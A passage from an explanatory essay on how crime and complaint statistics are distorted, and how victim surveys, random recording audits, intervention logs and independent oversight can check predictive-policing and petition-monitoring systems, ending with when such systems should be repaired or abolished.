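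The article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, software may help a detective assess a suspect whom a witness saw at the scene. The preamble also exempts from the ban analysis that doesn't profile individuals, such as using known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs. Forecasts of burglary by place would generally fall outside the ban for the same reason.

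The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. Companies can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its public authorities, including the police, can be fined. It is unclear whether any regulator has enforced the ban yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover crime predictions not based solely on profiling, but it did not propose delaying the ban.

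A system like Chicago's would be hard to classify under the ban. An officer who acted on the score alone would probably be relying on profiling, but a department could argue that the ban didn't apply because its staff also considered other information, as Chicago's police said they did. The ban also covers only predictions that someone will commit a crime, not predictions that someone will be a victim, and a merged score combines the two.

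## Ways to check and repair the target

A government that wants to know whether a falling count is good news needs a second measurement that the officials being graded can't change. The crime-victim survey is the best-developed example.

### Asking people directly

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit households and ask people aged 16 and over which crimes they have suffered in the past year. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the results, considers the survey reliable for trends because changes in police recording don't affect it. According to the radio station LBC, police in England and Wales recorded 4.2 million crimes in 2014/15 and 6.6 million about a decade later. Yet the survey's estimate of violent incidents fell by 36%, from 1.5 million in the year to March 2016 to 939,000 in the year to June 2026. Recorded violence grew mainly because police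 got better at recording it, so a model trained on police figures would have wrongly shown the country becoming much more violent.

The same method would work for disputes. Suppose a town of 10,000 households has 100 serious disputes on record, and a survey suggests that there were really 250. The recording rate is 100 ÷ 250 = 0.4. A year later the record holds only 60. What that means depends on a second survey:

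| Second survey's estimate | Recording rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.40 | Disputes fell by 40% |
| 200 | 0.30 | Disputes fell by a fifth, and a smaller share entered the record |
| 250 | 0.24 | There were as many disputes as before, but fewer entered the record |

Surveys have sampling error, so the answer is rarely this clear. If 25 of 1,000 randomly chosen households had a dispute, the estimate for the town is 250, but the true number could easily be from 150 to 350. The recording rate could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.65. If only 15 households report a dispute the next year, the estimate falls to 150, but a drop of that size could be due to chance. The town would need about four times as many interviews to be reasonably sure that disputes had become rarer.

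Even national surveys have this problem with rare events. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that Americans told the police about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. In a single year, the share rose from 42% to 73% for robbery and fell from 46% to 24% for rape and sexual assault. Both changes are statistically significant, but the government had moved half the households to a new questionnaire that year. The 109,341 people who still answered the old one would have reported at most about 250 robberies. Such large swings in opposite directions look more like the effect of small samples than a sudden change in victims' habits.

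Survey estimates also depend on how the questions are worded. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) shows that the new questionnaire produced an estimate of 8.2 million violent crimes for 2024, compared with 6.7 million from the old one. Changing questionnaires can therefore make the recording rate appear to fall even when police haven't changed what they do. On the new questionnaire, the rate of property crime fell by 19% in 2025, while police records compiled in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) show a fall of 12.4%. The two sources have different weaknesses, so property crime very probably fell, though it's less clear by how much.

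A household survey also misses people. The English one leaves out prisons, care homes and student halls, and it doesn't cover crimes against businesses. A similar survey of grievances in a Chinese city would miss petitioners in detention and might miss builders living in dormitories, who are among those most likely to be owed wages. The English survey's response rate has also fallen to 48%, though the Office for National Statistics says this has had little effect on its reliability. That would be harder to believe of a survey about local officials, because people who fear them would probably be more likely to refuse to take part.

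### When people are afraid to answer

Victims of domestic violence may not disclose it to an interviewer, so the English survey lets people answer those questions privately. A list experiment gives more protection. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive one added, such as "I decided not to complain because I was afraid." Everyone says only how many statements are true of them, so nobody knows who counted the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, about 20% of people were afraid to complain.

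List experiments can produce very different results from direct questioning. The review by 李 cites a study of vote-buying in Nicaragua in which 2.4% of people admitted receiving an offer when asked directly, while a list experiment put the figure at 24.3%. But with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error could be about 12 percentage points either way, so the method suits common experiences like fear better than rare ones like a serious dispute. It also doesn't help if people suspect that the interviewer works for the police.

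Researchers can check some official figures without asking anyone. 李 describes a study that used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate China's economic growth from 1992 to 2012, and found that growth was about one percentage point a year lower than the official figure. Another study compared official air-quality readings in 37 Chinese cities with visibility and satellite data, and found signs that officials had adjusted readings near the pass mark. An air sensor could check whether a chemical plant had stopped giving off gas, and bank records could show whether builders had been paid, but no instrument can count the people who think a court ruling was unfair.

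### Auditing the record at random

A survey shows how much is missing from a record but not where it went missing. In January 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales began checking every force, because of concerns that performance targets were distorting crime records. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* describes the method, using the inspectorate's current name. In the audits from 2021 to 2025, forces handed over three months of incidents, and auditors picked 19,414 at random. They listened to the original phone calls, decided which crimes the police should have recorded, and checked whether they had. These are the estimated shares recorded:

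| Audits | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

In 2014, police failed to record a third of the violent crimes that people reported but only 11% of the burglaries, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*.

The improvement seems mostly real. The last row isn't fully comparable, because since May 2023 police have usually had to record only one crime when a victim reports several by the same person, such as stalking and criminal damage. But most of the rise came before that change. All nine forces interviewed for the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* said the inspections had been instrumental in improving their records.

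Forces can also get worse at recording crime. Sussex recorded 94.6% of reported crime in 2016 but 85.6% in the 2021–22 round, and Devon and Cornwall fell from 93.4% to 84%. Inspectors come only every three to five years. Pressure to record more crime can also lead forces to record too much. Of the 16,257 crime records that HMICFRS checked, 379 shouldn't have existed, often in forces that were trying hard to improve. Some officers recorded crimes just in case, which would have improved their force's score in an audit that looked only for missing records.

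The weakest result is the most relevant to neighbourhood disputes. When police closed an incident as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, they recorded only 51.9% of the crimes it involved. Half of the missing crimes were harassment. This gap remains in England and Wales after a decade of audits, so a grid worker's log of quarrels probably misses an even larger share.

Audits also miss everyone who never contacted the police, because they start from what people reported:

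recording rate = share that people report × share of reports that officials record

If people report half of all crimes and police record 80% of those reports, the recording rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If police record 95% of reports instead, the rate rises to 0.475, and recorded crime grows by 19% without any extra crime. Before the first inspection was complete, the UK government said that a rise caused by better recording "should be welcomed". Governments need to say this in advance, or honest recording will look like failure. In the year to June 2026, for example, recorded robbery rose by 10%, mainly because police had improved how they recorded robberies of businesses. Robberies of personal property fell by 7%.

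### Sending inspectors past the local level

*Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016), an article in *The China Quarterly*, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has developed ways for higher authorities to get raw data directly, because local officials have reasons to distort the figures they pass up. Bypassing several levels at once can make a large difference. If villages, townships and counties each pass on 70% of complaints, the city above them receives only 34%.

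The people being inspected can still stage what inspectors see. 李 describes a three-year study of an English school at risk of closure. Before an inspection, staff rehearsed their answers, and some pupils were hidden or sent elsewhere. A county that knows when inspectors are coming could hide petitioners or send them away too, so inspectors would need to choose addresses at random and arrive without notice. They would also need to be hard to bribe, unlike the staff in Beijing who deleted petitions for money.

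Inspectors' findings can also give officials a reason to hide disputes, depending on how the findings are used. Petitioning in Beijing let people bypass local officials until the national ranking gave those officials a reason to block it. Inspectors could avoid this by grading a county on the share of serious disputes it records, rather than on how many they find. If they visited randomly chosen households, learned of 100 serious disputes, and found 40 of them in the county's log, the grade would be based on the 40%. Officials would gain nothing by inventing entries, because invented disputes wouldn't match any the inspectors had found. They could still gain by frightening residents into silence before the visit.

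None of this helps when the grievance is about central policy. In late 2022, inspectors from Beijing could have learned that people hated the lockdowns, but they reported to the leaders who had ordered the lockdowns.

### Logging interventions and leaving some forecasts alone

If officials acted on a forecast, even a perfect record of disputes wouldn't show whether the forecast was right, so a government also needs a log of what they did. Each entry should include the score, the time, the software version, the action that followed and the eventual outcome. Staff should also log places with low scores, or nobody will learn what the software misses. The urn correction for uneven patrols also needs this log, because it requires knowing where officers went.

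A log alone can't separate a false alarm from a dispute that a visit prevented. A lottery can. Suppose software flags 400 housing blocks, but the mediators have time to visit only 300. The district draws lots to decide which 100 to leave alone, then uses an independent survey to find out where serious disputes occurred:

| Blocks | Number | With a serious dispute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and visited | 300 | 45 | 15% |
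| Flagged but left alone | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not flagged or visited | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

The second row shows the software's accuracy. Without a visit, about 30% of its warnings would have come true. The visits roughly halved the risk and prevented about 45 disputes. Without the lottery, the district would have seen only the 15% and might have concluded that the software was half as accurate as it really was. The survey matters because mediators would notice more disputes in the blocks they visited, so their own log would understate the visits' effect.

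This lottery is easy to defend because the mediators couldn't have visited every block anyway. Ignoring a warning about a gas leak or someone likely to be shot would be wrong. When forecasts are used to detain people, the ethical problem is mainly with acting on the forecast, and leaving people alone would protect those the software had wrongly flagged. But officials are also least likely to agree in this case.

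A government can test the software by running it for some months without showing anyone its forecasts. Plainfield's unused crime predictions amounted to an unplanned test of this kind. The results may become outdated once officials start acting on the forecasts and people change their behaviour in response.

### Separating the people who record, forecast and get rewarded

The Office for Statistics Regulation found that English police forces now separate their recording and performance teams much more strictly than when they were more driven by targets. One force called this separation a "sterile corridor". Each force also has a crime registrar, who should not be part of performance monitoring.

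Many police forces have given a specialist unit the final say over crime records. Cleveland Police reintroduced such a unit as part of a general overhaul, and its recording accuracy rose from 83.4% to 96.4%. But London's Metropolitan Police has had one for many years, and its accuracy went from 89.5% to 91.7%, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error. A separate unit probably helps most when senior officers also want accurate figures.

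Forecasters also need to be independent of the people who choose the label and run the test. A developer who does both and gets paid for a good result has an incentive to choose a label that is easy to predict. EMBERS avoided part of this problem by having an outside organisation code the protests.

Separate offices don't help much if they have the same boss, as in J. Prefecture, where the propaganda department kept most accusations against the prefecture from reaching the province. A county's petition office, police and data bureau may all depend on the same party secretary for promotion. Rewarding officials less for good numbers can help in such places. The State Council took a step in that direction in 2025, when it warned against focusing too narrowly on hotline rankings.

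### Was the complaint settled, and was it safe to make?

Even an accurate count of complaints doesn't show what happened to them. An office could be scored on whether each problem was gone six months later. Someone outside the office would check, for example, whether the wages had arrived, the sewer had stopped leaking, or the court's order had been carried out. Paying a petitioner in return for a promise to stop petitioning shouldn't count as resolving a complaint unless someone has also looked into the complaint itself.

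Researchers need to measure separately whether people can complain safely. Tapp and Coen list fear of reprisal among the reasons American crime victims don't go to the police. A year after people complain, researchers could ask them whether they have lost a job, received a police visit or been locked up, and whether they would complain again. They could put the same questions to similar people who hadn't complained, to see whether complaining made these events more likely.

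The people who suffered most may be impossible to reach. Suppose researchers try to contact 100 complainants, 60 answer, and 54 of those say that nothing bad happened to them. An official could report that complaining was safe for 90%, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if the 40 missing people were all in detention or too afraid to answer, to 94%, if they were all fine. Researchers should report that range and try to find out where the 40 people are.

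### What a government can't check by itself

A government without a free press or independent courts can do some of this. It can log interventions and audit its records at random while keeping the results secret. It has some reason to do so, because bad data misleads it too. 李 notes that since 2017 several Chinese provinces and cities have admitted to faking economic data and begun to correct their figures.

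Without outsiders, it is harder to get the public to trust the results. In Britain, the London police officer James Patrick publicly alleged that officers everywhere were manipulating crime figures. The statistics regulator then withdrew the figures' official seal of quality in 2014 and has not restored it, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). The inspectorate publishes results for each force by name. Even there, speaking up could be risky. Patrick said he was forced to resign, according to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*.

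This kind of openness matters most for surveys about fear and for any measure of whether complaining is safe. People have to believe that an honest answer won't reach the officials it concerns. If it does and those officials punish them, they need a court that can rule against the officials and a newspaper that can report the case. Otherwise, a survey may find no fear because people are too frightened to report it.

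### When a better target would do more harm

The strongest reason to abolish some of these systems instead of repairing them is that better measurement helps whoever uses it. Software that perfectly predicted which petitioners would travel to Beijing would let police stop all of them. Today a petitioner can sometimes get there by paying cash and switching off his phone, but fixing the labels and reducing the missing data would remove that chance. An honest survey of discontent could likewise show police which neighbourhoods to watch.

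One argument for repair is that errors also hurt people. The Xinjiang platform flagged people for phone calls and family visits, and a more accurate system might have flagged fewer of them. But where officials have to meet an arrest quota, greater accuracy may change who is detained without reducing the number of people detained. And if the label were disloyalty or religious practice, a perfectly accurate platform would still have put people who had done nothing wrong in camps.

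One way to decide whether to repair or abolish a system is to ask what would happen to the people or places it flags if its forecasts were always right. Correctly forecasting a burst sewer gets the sewer fixed, and correctly forecasting unpaid wages could get builders their money before they have to protest, so both systems are worth repairing. A system that correctly forecasts that a woman will petition gets her locked in her home. It should be abolished, because she should be free to petition. Some systems fall in between, such as a camera that counts a crowd. Its count can be used to prevent a crush or to help police break up a march, so it matters who receives the warning and what the law lets them do with it.

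If a system is abolished, officials may go back to handwritten lists and telephone quotas, which are even harder to check. A ban also has to be enforced. The EU's ban on some predictions of individual crime relies on regulators and courts that can act against the police, and the countries whose systems most need abolishing often have neither. Even where nobody can make the police switch a system off, outside engineers and researchers can refuse to improve it, for instance when they are asked to increase the accuracy of software that flags petitioners.
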